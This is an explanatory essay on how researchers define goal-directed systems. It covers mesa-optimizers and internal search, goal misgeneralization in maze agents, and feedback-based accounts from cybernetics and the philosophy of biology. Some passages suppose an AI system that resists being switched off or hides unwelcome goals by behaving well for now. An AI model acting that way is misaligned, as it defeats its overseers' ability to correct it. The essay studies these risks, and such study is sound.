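# What makes a system goal-directed: internal search, feedback and convergence on a target

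## What it means for a system to have a goal

A goal-directed system is one that pursues some outcome. People are the most familiar example, but biologists also apply the term to beavers and blood platelets, and AI researchers apply it to programs that play chess or carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers disagree about what pursuing an outcome requires. Some say the system must search among its options for those that score well on an objective, which is a rule for scoring outcomes or plans. Others require only that it reach the same end from many starting points and correct for disturbances on the way. On a third view, a system has a goal when describing it as having one best explains what it does. Philosophers and biologists have long debated the question, and it has become pressing in AI safety, where much of the worry is about machines that pursue the wrong outcome.

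Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees all winter. A thermostat could keep it there by comparing the temperature with a set point and running the heater whenever the room is too cold. A timer could do so by running the heater on a fixed schedule that happens to suit the weather. A program called a planner could also do so by simulating many ways of heating the room over the next few hours, scoring each by how far the simulated temperature strays from 20 degrees, and carrying out the best one.

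Planners of this kind already control the heating in houses. Engineers call the method model predictive control. The program combines a model of how the building gains and loses heat with a weather forecast, and repeats its calculation as the hours pass. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) cites a field study in which such a controller used 26 to 49 per cent less energy for heating and cooling than an ordinary on-off controller. It also warns that a planner scored only on temperature can use more energy, so the savings depend heavily on what the objective includes.

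Most people would say that, of the three systems, the planner has a goal and the timer doesn't, but they disagree about the thermostat. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes the behaviour of thermostats and amoebas, but not rocks, as "wantlike". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally, which excludes the thermostat.

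While the weather stays the same, a record of the room's temperature can't show whether a timer, a thermostat or a planner is controlling the heater. If someone opens a window in January, the timer lets the room get colder, because nothing about the room affects when it runs the heater. The thermostat runs the heater for longer, and the planner makes a new plan from the new temperature reading. If a cooling unit then replaces the heater on the same switch, the thermostat turns it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder still. A planner would leave the unit off if its model had been corrected to include the change, but with the old model it would do no better than the thermostat.

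Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and the board and chooses its move by minimax, a procedure that works through the possible continuations assuming both sides play their best. The other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to "any opponent with half a brain". On Shah's account, saying that a system pursues a goal means that one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. The fear that an AI system will stop people from switching it off is a prediction of this kind, so it applies much more strongly to a system that works out what serves its goal than to one that looks up its moves in a table.

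The comparison is somewhat biased toward minimax, because minimax receives the new rules as an input while nobody rewrites the table. The same problem arises with the planner and the cooling unit. How well a goal carries over depends partly on whether the system receives information about the change.

### Meaning, evidence and mechanism

People arguing about goals tend to confuse three questions: what "goal-directed" should mean, how an observer could tell whether a system qualifies, and what mechanism produces its behaviour. Everyone knows how a thermostat works and can watch what it does, so people who still disagree about whether it has a goal must be disagreeing about the meaning of the word. But two people who agree on the meaning can still disagree about whether a large neural network has a goal, because neither of them knows what goes on inside it.

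Biologists have had this trouble for longer, and Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mistakes in action* that they still have no consensus on what "goal-directed" means. Hill and colleagues object to definitions that assume a particular explanation of the behavior. A bird might build its nest by running through a fixed series of movements, by responding to cues from the half-finished nest, or by drawing on memory and learning. Observation and experiment are needed to decide between these explanations, and a definition that allowed only one would prejudge the result. Hill and colleagues therefore describe the phenomenon first. Goal-directed actions bear on something in the environment, have to start and stop at the right time, and can go wrong. Blood clotting fits this description, though platelets are not thought to have desires. Platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids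 on collagen, a protein that an injury reliably exposes to them, rather than detecting the injury itself.

Hubinger and colleagues define "optimizer" by internal structure rather than by behavior, and they state that a system's inputs and outputs are not enough to determine whether it is one. This definition is reasonable if the concern is the mechanism itself. But it is a mistake to treat evidence that a system reliably reaches an outcome as proof that it searches.

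Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for telling whether a system has a goal. They give two reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. A system with unwelcome goals may also behave well because good behaviour is useful to it for now.

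An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how hard it can be to infer a goal from behaviour. They had a language model navigate small grid mazes to a goal square, and in some mazes they left a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. These counts fit either a second, weaker goal or a habit learned from text in which keys matter. They also decoded a coarse map of the maze from inside the model, including rough information about the model's own position and the goal's.

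In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either route leads to an objective measure. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, an observer cannot tell from its path whether it is after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the cheese is removed, a mouse that is looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one that is wandering. To test the inside route, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the great many arrangements of weights that can implement the same goal. The test was harsh, though, because it used raw weights. Arghal and colleagues did find information about the goal when they read the model's internal activity while it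 worked on a maze.

### What a system was made for and what it pursues

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it was optimised to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap has no goal because it doesn't optimise for anything. Similarly, nothing in the heating timer aims at 20 degrees, although whoever wrote the timetable may well have done so.

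This gap is harder to see in machine learning, and describing it takes a few terms. A *policy* maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, while a neural network's is encoded in millions or billions of numbers called parameters. *Training* adjusts the parameters so that the policy scores better on an *objective* that people have chosen. *Deployment* is the use of the system after training, in conditions that may differ from those it was trained in. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a heating controller that learned its policy through offline training on historical data and was then deployed for 30 days in an occupied house in Lafayette, Indiana. Its objective was to keep temperature deviations, total energy use and peak energy use low.

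The training objective shapes the policy during training, but, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the network's behaviour no longer depends on that objective afterwards. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score there, so training cannot favour one goal over the other. An agent later placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors may turn out to have learned either goal.

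*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When tested with the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The paper calls the cheese the intended objective and the corner the behavioural objective, meaning the one the policy appears to pursue, judging by behaviour alone. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network from the same work, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. This network went to the corner in some test mazes and to the cheese in others. The corner is therefore a fair first guess at the network's goal, but an inadequate description of its behaviour as a whole.

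### The standard test cases

Much of the argument over definitions comes down to how they sort a handful of examples. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, and Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, supply most of them:

- **Ball in a valley:** it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and does so again after a push.
- **Bottle cap:** it keeps water in, but does nothing to bring back a drop that has escaped.
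- **Thermostat:** it senses the temperature and switches the heater to correct it.
- **Tree:** it grows towards its full size, even after losing branches, and no part of it contains an evident statement of the target.
- **Guided missile:** it steers by its sensors, perhaps with a simple model of where the target is, and gets a single flight.
- **Chess program:** it compares a great many moves before it makes one.
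- **Maze-running network:** it learned to find cheese, and often heads for the place where the cheese used to be.

Almost everyone agrees that the chess program has a goal and the bottle cap doesn't. The accounts disagree about the ball, the thermostat, the tree and the missile. The maze-running network is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that some of the definitions can't be applied until people find out what it does internally.

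### Five matters that an account should address

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, keep raising the same five points when they discuss goal-directedness. These points are a useful yardstick, but they come from intuition, and no one has shown that a single property underlies them. Some in the field would rather look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and give up those arguments if no definition does.

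An account of goal-directedness needs to restrict what counts as a goal. If any rule for scoring the world's history counts, then everything has a goal, because one can always write a rule that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. Hubinger and colleagues observe that, by this standard, a bottle cap succeeds perfectly at behaving like a bottle cap.

The next consideration is explainability. Attributing a goal to a system should help explain and predict what it does, and should help more the more goal-directed the system is. It helps little with a thermostat, because a description of the switch is just as short. It helps a lot with a strong chess program, because a weak player can't predict the program's moves but can predict the result.

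A goal-directed system should also generalise, meaning it should adapt its behaviour when its surroundings change, but it can do this and still go wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in 25-step episodes to gather apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection. In 200-step test episodes, the monsters were often all dead after the early steps, yet this agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had therefore experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

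Far-sightedness, the fourth matter, mainly concerns people who work on AI risk, because a system has little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off unless distant consequences affect what it does. Psychologists will call a rat goal-directed when it presses a lever for food that arrives at once. The heating planner plans a few hours ahead, and the thermostat does not plan ahead at all.

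That leaves competence. A more goal-directed system should move towards its goal more efficiently, but it needs only a minimal ability to reach the goal eventually, because a poor chess player is trying to win just as a good one is. A thermostat whose heater is too small for the room will never reach 20 degrees in a hard frost, but many people would still say that it is directed at 20 degrees. That is harder to say if goals are defined by the states a system actually reaches.

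## Goals as internal search

On the strictest account, a system has a goal only if it searches for ways to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system.

The heating planner qualifies, and so do the algorithms that train neural networks, because they search through possible parameter settings for ones that do better on the training objective. A bottle cap does not qualify because it has no candidates to search through and no rule for scoring them.

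Hubinger and colleagues generally put image classifiers, networks that label pictures, in the same class as the bottle cap. Training searches for parameters that produce few wrong labels, and the finished network just computes a label from the pixels. This case is less clear than the cap. As *Searching for Search* (2022) points out, a classifier starts from an enormous variety of images and narrows them down, layer by layer, to a single answer. It also scores every possible label, though the score estimates how likely the label is to be right, not how well an outcome would serve an objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

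A clearer case is TreeQN, an agent that learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each available action. It does this by working through a branching tree of action sequences, using a compressed internal description of its surroundings to predict where each would lead. TreeQN's designers built in the tree search, but Hubinger and colleagues are interested in whether training could produce something similar in a network designed without search. They think this is possible in principle, partly because earlier experiments had shown that recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, can learn optimisation algorithms.

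### Mesa-objective and behavioural objective

If training produces an optimizer, there are two searches, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network it produces a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The base objective is the training objective. The *mesa-objective* is whatever the network's own search uses to score its options, and nobody chooses it directly.

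Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution, an analogy they call evocative but don't expect to survive close scrutiny. Evolution roughly selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Plants rely on responses that evolution has tuned, but people also make plans, and they rarely plan for the spread of their genes. A couple who decide not to have children may be achieving their own objective while doing badly by evolution's.

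A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective it appears to pursue. Formally, it is what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from behaviour the reward that the behaviour would maximise. Every object has a behavioural objective, even a brick, since a rule that rewards the brick for whatever it does will always fit. But such a rule is useless, because writing it down requires already knowing what the brick will do. An optimizer's behavioural objective should be more informative, since its search keeps picking outputs that serve the same mesa-objective.

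A system can also have an informative behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Evan Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Anyone watching would say that they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they ran mostly on heuristics that training had selected because they led to wins, with little internal search and no very coherent internal objective. He hesitated to give a thermostat even a behavioural objective, because it is so simple.

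To identify a system's mesa-objective, researchers need to know how the system uses the part that looks like an objective. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, described a badly written maze program in which the variable "my_utility" holds the length of the path and "my_maximizer" holds a function that minimises. Someone who could read only the names would conclude that the program looks for long paths, but it finds the shortest one. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of what "my_utility" specifies, because the program as a whole selects for that. Researchers could make the same mistake with a neural network if they found something inside it that resembles a goal but didn't find out how the rest of the network uses it.

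### Why define a goal by what is inside

A behavioural definition would be much easier to apply, but Hubinger defended the structural one because he wants to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Many different networks can do equally well on the same training data, and training produces some of them more often than others, a tendency called inductive bias. Determining whether this bias favours optimizers requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside, and in particular how simple it is.

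Filan objected that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, selects mainly on behaviour. It adjusts the parameters to improve the network's outputs, and researchers know far more about those outputs than about the internals. Hubinger agreed, but replied that behaviour during training doesn't show whether a network searches or uses a bundle of heuristics that gives the same answers. It also doesn't show which of two goals a network has learned, as with the red doors. These networks may act very differently in new situations. Because they all score the same in training, only inductive bias can explain why training produces one rather than another.

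In a comment on Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, suggests that people also assume search because it lets them talk about a system's objective without running into the trouble with bricks.

These are good reasons to have a word for networks that search, but they don't show that only such networks have goals. Someone who thought a thermostat has a goal could also ask how likely training is to produce a thermostat-like network, and would need, for the same reason, to know what such a network looks like inside.

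### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that training will sometimes produce search. One is that search works well across varied situations. A training algorithm has to find heuristics that work in every situation the network might meet, whereas a network that searches only has to find a good action for its current situation.

They express this in a small model. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. The trained network applies x bits of its own search in each situation, and producing a network that can do so costs f(x) bits of training. There are N situations, and each needs a completely different policy, so training must divide what is left of its budget among them. The total for each situation is then

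(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training will favour the x that makes this largest. Suppose, for example, that each bit of internal search costs ten bits of training. With five situations, spending those ten bits on heuristics gives each situation two bits, which beats the one bit it would get from search. With a hundred situations, the heuristics give each only a tenth of a bit, and search still gives one.

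Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common, which biases the result towards search. In chess, for example, a heuristic that helps in one position usually helps in thousands of others, so training does not have to start again for each.

The other reason is that training tends to favour simpler policies, and a policy that searches can be much shorter to describe than one that lists what to do. Writing out every turn of a long maze takes a lot of space, but a general method for finding a path takes the same small amount however long the maze is. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if the network had trained on only one.

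In the interview, Hubinger contrasted search with a lookup table, which is huge but quick because it stores all the answers and only needs to find the right one. Search takes less space but more time, so training that penalises slow computation should make it less likely. A system has no reason to search in noughts and crosses, where a few rules are enough for perfect play. But the best chess and Go programs of 2019 had search built in by hand, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something similar.

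Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, accepts that search is compact but denies that gradient descent rewards this kind of compactness. Human programmers like short programs because saving their own time matters more to them than saving the computer's. Bogosort, an extreme case, shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it is hopelessly slow. A neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent selects for the parameters that perform best within those limits. Any computation used to compare options is then unavailable for running a better policy directly, and a short description brings little or no benefit to make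 up for that.

Vendrov allows for some exceptions. Random mazes have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so a network might well learn to search them. Evolution had a reason to favour short descriptions, because it had to specify the brain through a limited genome, so human brains are a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce. He also limits his claim to search, and thinks gradient descent could easily produce a network that represents an outcome and steers towards it as a thermostat does.

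John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, replied that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, while Wentworth uses it for any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Trying whole plans one by one is the least efficient way to do this. A good problem-solver breaks the problem into smaller ones and solves each by the same method, which makes it worthwhile to have a general method that accepts any goal. It also relies on heuristics that are useful for many different goals. *Searching for Search* gives the example of planning a long journey, where the traveller must book a flight and get to the airport almost regardless of the destination. If such heuristics are common, general search need not be slow, and there is reason to expect training to produce it.

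In the exchange that followed, Vendrov pointed out that Wentworth's description covers Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly without trying out any candidate solutions, and he found it strange to call that search. Vendrov's argument works against networks that try out thousands of options and is much weaker against Wentworth's kind of problem-solver. But Wentworth's definition is a problem for anyone who wants to base the notion of a goal on search, because it makes comparing candidates optional and mainly requires that the system take in a representation of the goal and work out what to do about it.

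*Searching for Search* notes that a transformer, the design behind most large language models, passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence for a single prediction. A layer also can't pass its output back to itself, so a network that needs the same routine several times has to learn a separate copy for each use. That removes much of search's advantage in compactness. But models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they can use each step to work out the next. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that being able to store and recall intermediate results would make search more likely.

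All of these arguments rest on general principles. Hubinger said in the interview that he had no "really strong results" on how simple search is for a neural network, because researchers didn't understand inductive biases well enough. He also guessed that most networks at the time were not mesa-optimizers.

### Whether a goal requires search

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that pushes consistently towards a harmful outcome, and they treat search as what would make it do so. In a footnote they call this a reasonable assumption, but say it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient" for a system to have a coherent objective. OpenAI Five suggests that search is not necessary, if Hubinger was right about it. Search might not be sufficient either, since a network could search before every move and still score its options by a different rule each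 time.

Hubinger has since described the problem without mentioning search. In the 2019 paper, "inner alignment" meant making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the training objective. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses the term for ensuring that models don't generalise in harmful ways. He still expects that enough training on tasks with long-term effects in the world, such as running a company, would produce coherent agents with long-term goals, because such tasks require such agents. This argument would hold whether or not the agents compare candidate plans internally.

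Humans are an awkward case for the 2019 definition, even though they are the main example of mesa-optimizers given with it and people invented the idea of a goal to describe themselves. Filan observed that he spends much of his time on something like autopilot. He jumps at loud noises, does what is in his calendar, and cooks when hungry, without comparing all the possible courses of his life. Vendrov adds that even when solving problems, people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which he calls "not very search-like".

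Hubinger replied that it would be impractical to run a large search before moving each muscle, and that a system can be an optimizer without doing so. People sometimes consider several strategies and choose between them, and this planning can change the habits they follow the rest of the time. He concluded that humans are mesa-optimizers, though not a central example. This answers the autopilot objection fairly well, but is less successful at showing that humans meet the requirement that the system explicitly represent its objective. Hubinger said that he couldn't state what the human objective is, and that people had long been trying to answer that question. Someone choosing between two jobs compares options, but may have no fixed rule for scoring them and may work out what matters while deciding.

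Humans meet the definition only if it allows a system to search occasionally, among a few options, using a rule that nobody can write down. Many trained networks might then qualify too. If the definition excludes humans, it can't be an account of goals in general, although it might still pick out an important kind of machine.

### A represented goal without search

One response to these difficulties is to require that a system have an objective, but not that it search. Demski considers this in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, where he asks whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to plan. He notes that strategies range from brute-force search to lookup tables, with no obvious place to draw a line. Some strategies that involve no search would still pass his test. For example, someone who uses calculus to find the best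 dimensions for a box calculates the answer directly, but still has to know what "best" means and, separately, how the box's volume depends on its sides.

Demski's main argument is about consistency. If a network has learned one bad habit because it happened to work in training, there is no particular reason for its other habits to be bad in the same direction. But if the network has compressed what it learned into a goal and uses that goal each time it acts, an error in the goal will push all its actions the same way. Someone who fears systematic pursuit of the wrong outcome would therefore look for a represented goal. Demski also finds it natural to say that a system that doesn't recognise any goal behind its own strategy doesn't have one, at least in a mechanistic sense.

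However, he does not think people should guard only against systems that search internally. A system that steers effectively towards a bad outcome is as dangerous as one that searches its way there. He suggests that explicit representation may be the more useful criterion in practice, because researchers might be able to build a theory around it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adopts a criterion between Demski's and the 2019 one. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The goal may be a separate component that scores predicted outcomes, or it may be implicit in a network without such a component. A policy can have several such goals, and they may conflict. Where the goal and the knowledge are separate,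 improving one does not improve the other, so a policy with a mistaken goal and a better model of the world will plan more competently towards the wrong outcomes.

Psychologists have long used a test that fits this criterion. They teach a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that if the rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, that is evidence that it represents a goal, and if it keeps going there, it is probably acting from habit. A rat that stops has combined what it wants with a new fact about the world. The test does not show whether the rat compared several routes, so it can provide evidence of a represented goal but not of search.

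In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Xu (2021) asks how far such internal features can be inferred from behaviour. He compares two kinds of honesty. Someone who usually says what is true is honest in the behavioural sense, while honesty in the mechanistic sense requires caring about the truth. Similarly, a system is behaviourally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it predicts what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal. His central conjecture is that behaviourally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed, given certain assumptions, which might include a complicated enough goal and a varied enough environment.

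Xu divides this conjecture into three smaller ones. The first is that a system that tends to achieve its goal will contain explicit optimisation. The second is that a system that does so reliably will contain optimisation that holds up when conditions change. The third is that a system that appears to have a fairly simple goal will represent that goal explicitly. He doesn't prove these, but he lists the questions that would settle them, such as how much optimisation training can store in heuristics. Hubinger's guess about OpenAI Five, if correct, counts against the first, because Dota 2 is a complicated game that the agents won reliably.

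The conjecture about explicit representation is also open to doubt. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system that has it. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may respond only to something yellow, and its surroundings make this a search for cheese. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that when mice carried out tasks with several steps, their brain cells tracked progress towards the next goal in a form that carried over between tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, so long as it keeps track of its progress.

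## Goals as error correction by feedback

A mouse that tracks its progress can correct itself when it goes off course. On a view that dates from the Second World War, having a goal consists in this kind of correction. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, is the classic statement of this view. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. The project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and the goal.

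Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They call its behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to some other object or event. They admit that this is vague and make it more precise with the engineering concept of feedback, in which the effects of a system's output return as input. Positive feedback adds to the original signal. In negative feedback, the returning signal depends on how far the system is from its goal and changes the output to reduce that distance.

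Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Suppose it steers by the noise of a ship. When the noise comes from the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left. This brings the noise closer to straight ahead, and the rudder straightens as the error shrinks. If the ship turns away, the error grows again and so does the correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such a machine "intrinsically purposeful". A clock is not purposeful in this sense, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition. A gun isn't either, because nothing in it depends on hitting a target, even if the person firing it has one.

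Scientists had come to distrust teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback removes that difficulty. The torpedo turns left because of the noise reaching it now, and the collision that may follow does not cause the turn.

In this account, the torpedo does not need to compare possible courses, though it may need to predict. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes more prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat prediction as a way to make feedback more effective, but count the amoeba's behaviour as purposeful without it.

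Rosenblueth and colleagues explain fast movements less satisfactorily. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that signals from its eyes could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. They classify this strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They can reconcile the two claims by saying that signals from the frog guided the snake's aim before it struck. But then the snake makes no corrections during the strike, like a gunner who aims carefully and fires. Either a system can have a goal without continuous correction, or the goal belongs to the whole hunt and not to the strike.

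### Persistence and plasticity

After the war, philosophers of biology took up the idea and tried to state it without relying on a particular mechanism. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff wanted an account that would apply equally to people, organisms without intentions and machines. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite emphasised that a goal-directed system can reach its goal in varied circumstances. Ernest Nagel developed the most detailed version between 1961 and 1979, which rests on two properties.

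*Persistence* is a system's tendency to return to a course towards its goal after a perturbation, a disturbance that changes the system's state while it runs. *Plasticity* is its ability to find such a course from many starting points. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) applies both terms to a torpedo guided towards a ship. The torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards the ship after a passing pod of whales draws it off course, and plastic if it can find the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

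Both properties can be tested by moving the ship or the launch site and watching what happens. But in one or two dimensions, even something that wanders at random will eventually reach any given point if no boundary or repelling force keeps it away. Lee and McShea therefore measure persistence as how much more often than chance a system moves towards the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how much longer its path gets as the starting distance increases, compared with a system that heads straight for the goal. They tested these measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and found that the two properties seem to be partly independent. The measures do not show whether a system has a goal, because the experimenter has to choose one before measuring.

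*Teleology* (Tugby, 2024) sets out Nagel's definition of goal-directedness, which concerns how a system's parts compensate for one another. Suppose a system with parts A, B and C is in some state G, and a change in A would take it out of G if B and C stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if B and C instead change so that it stays in G or moves back towards it, and if the same holds for changes in the other parts. Nagel later illustrated this with the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When someone drinks a lot, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less. On Nagel's view, goal-directedness comes in degrees, because a system is more directed the wider the range of changes it can compensate for.

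### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl is a problem for this definition because it is both persistent and plastic. The same is true of a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel thought that if these counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the concept would be useless.

He tried to exclude them by requiring that the variables governing a system be independent, meaning that at any moment the value of one is compatible with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and reduce its supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. For the ball, the laws of motion fix both the displacing force and the restoring force, so neither can vary freely.

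Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests several readings of this requirement and finds that none works. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band independently of gravity. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet under it. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the correction excludes every regulator that works properly, because a good regulator makes the correction match the disturbance.

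Nagel's last version allows for that match so long as the system's own structure produces it. The test is whether the match disappears when the system is taken apart, as it does with the governor. But the ball also stops rolling back if someone smashes the bowl, so it passes the test too. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, adds that a governor obeys the laws of nature as much as a ball does, and that there seems to be no principled way to separate lawlike mechanisms from others. The independence requirement therefore fails. People notice that one component of the governor system responds to the engine's speed and acts back on it, and independence describes that poorly.

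A simpler definition requires negative feedback. This excludes a ball, which has nothing that acts as a sensor, but includes the governor and the thermostat. The drawback is that the definition specifies a mechanism, which Nagel had hoped to avoid.

Others would count the ball as goal-directed. *Teleology* suggests that, since goal-directedness comes in degrees, one could say that the ball has a little of it and a homing missile a great deal. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener were already willing to count a magnetic compass. Bedau objects that a broken system would then count as directed at whatever wrong state it settles into. This objection is serious for biologists, who need to be able to say that a diseased organ is failing at something, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to know what a faulty machine will do next.

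Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) offers a more recent version in terms of dynamical systems. It defines a goal as an attractor, a state or set of states towards which a system tends to move, that lies far from equilibrium. This excludes a ball at rest, which is at equilibrium and needs no energy to stay there. A candle flame might still qualify, because it keeps its shape only by burning fuel.

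Bedau's own solution is to require that the behaviour benefit something. An animal might keep its balance with an organ containing a small ball in a bowl. The physics is the same as before, but the ball's return to the bottom now benefits the animal, so Bedau concludes that the organ is part of a goal-directed system. But some goal-directed behaviour benefits nobody. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could pursue innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. It would be strange to say that such a weapon had no target because hitting it benefited no one.

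### Goals that are absent, missed or hard to tell apart

Most people would say that a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse. The philosopher Israel Scheffler devised this example as an objection to Braithwaite's theory. It is an even stronger objection to theories that require feedback, because a mouse that doesn't exist can't send the cat any signals. The same problem arises with people who searched for the philosopher's stone, which nobody could ever have found.

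A defender of a purely behavioural theory can reply that the waiting cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, thinks this is probably the best hope for such a theory, but finds that it keeps running into counterexamples. Suppose the cat's owner would have arrived with salmon just as the mouse came out. The cat would have gone for the salmon, even though it had been waiting for a mouse. The defender can add that the cat's psychology must stay the same while the mouse is running, but something outside the cat might still prevent the chase. The defender can then rule out all obstacles, but if an obstacle is anything that prevents the catch, the claim is only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

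These cases show that no single "if" statement defines a goal. Such statements can still be useful evidence, since someone who offered the cat mice, toys and salmon would learn a good deal about what it was waiting for. A deeper difficulty is that something about the cat must make these statements true. If that something is the cat's goal, the theory's explanation of goals is circular.

Adams proposed in 1979 that the feedback comes from comparison with an internal representation of the target. On this view, a cat can wait for a mouse that isn't there, because the cat's own internal state determines what it is waiting for. In a thermostat, the position of the dial represents the temperature to be reached. Tugby doubts that such a simple device can literally represent anything. The choice of word matters little here, because the dial certainly determines which temperatures the thermostat corrects.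 But the cat needs something closer to an idea of a mouse than to a dial setting.

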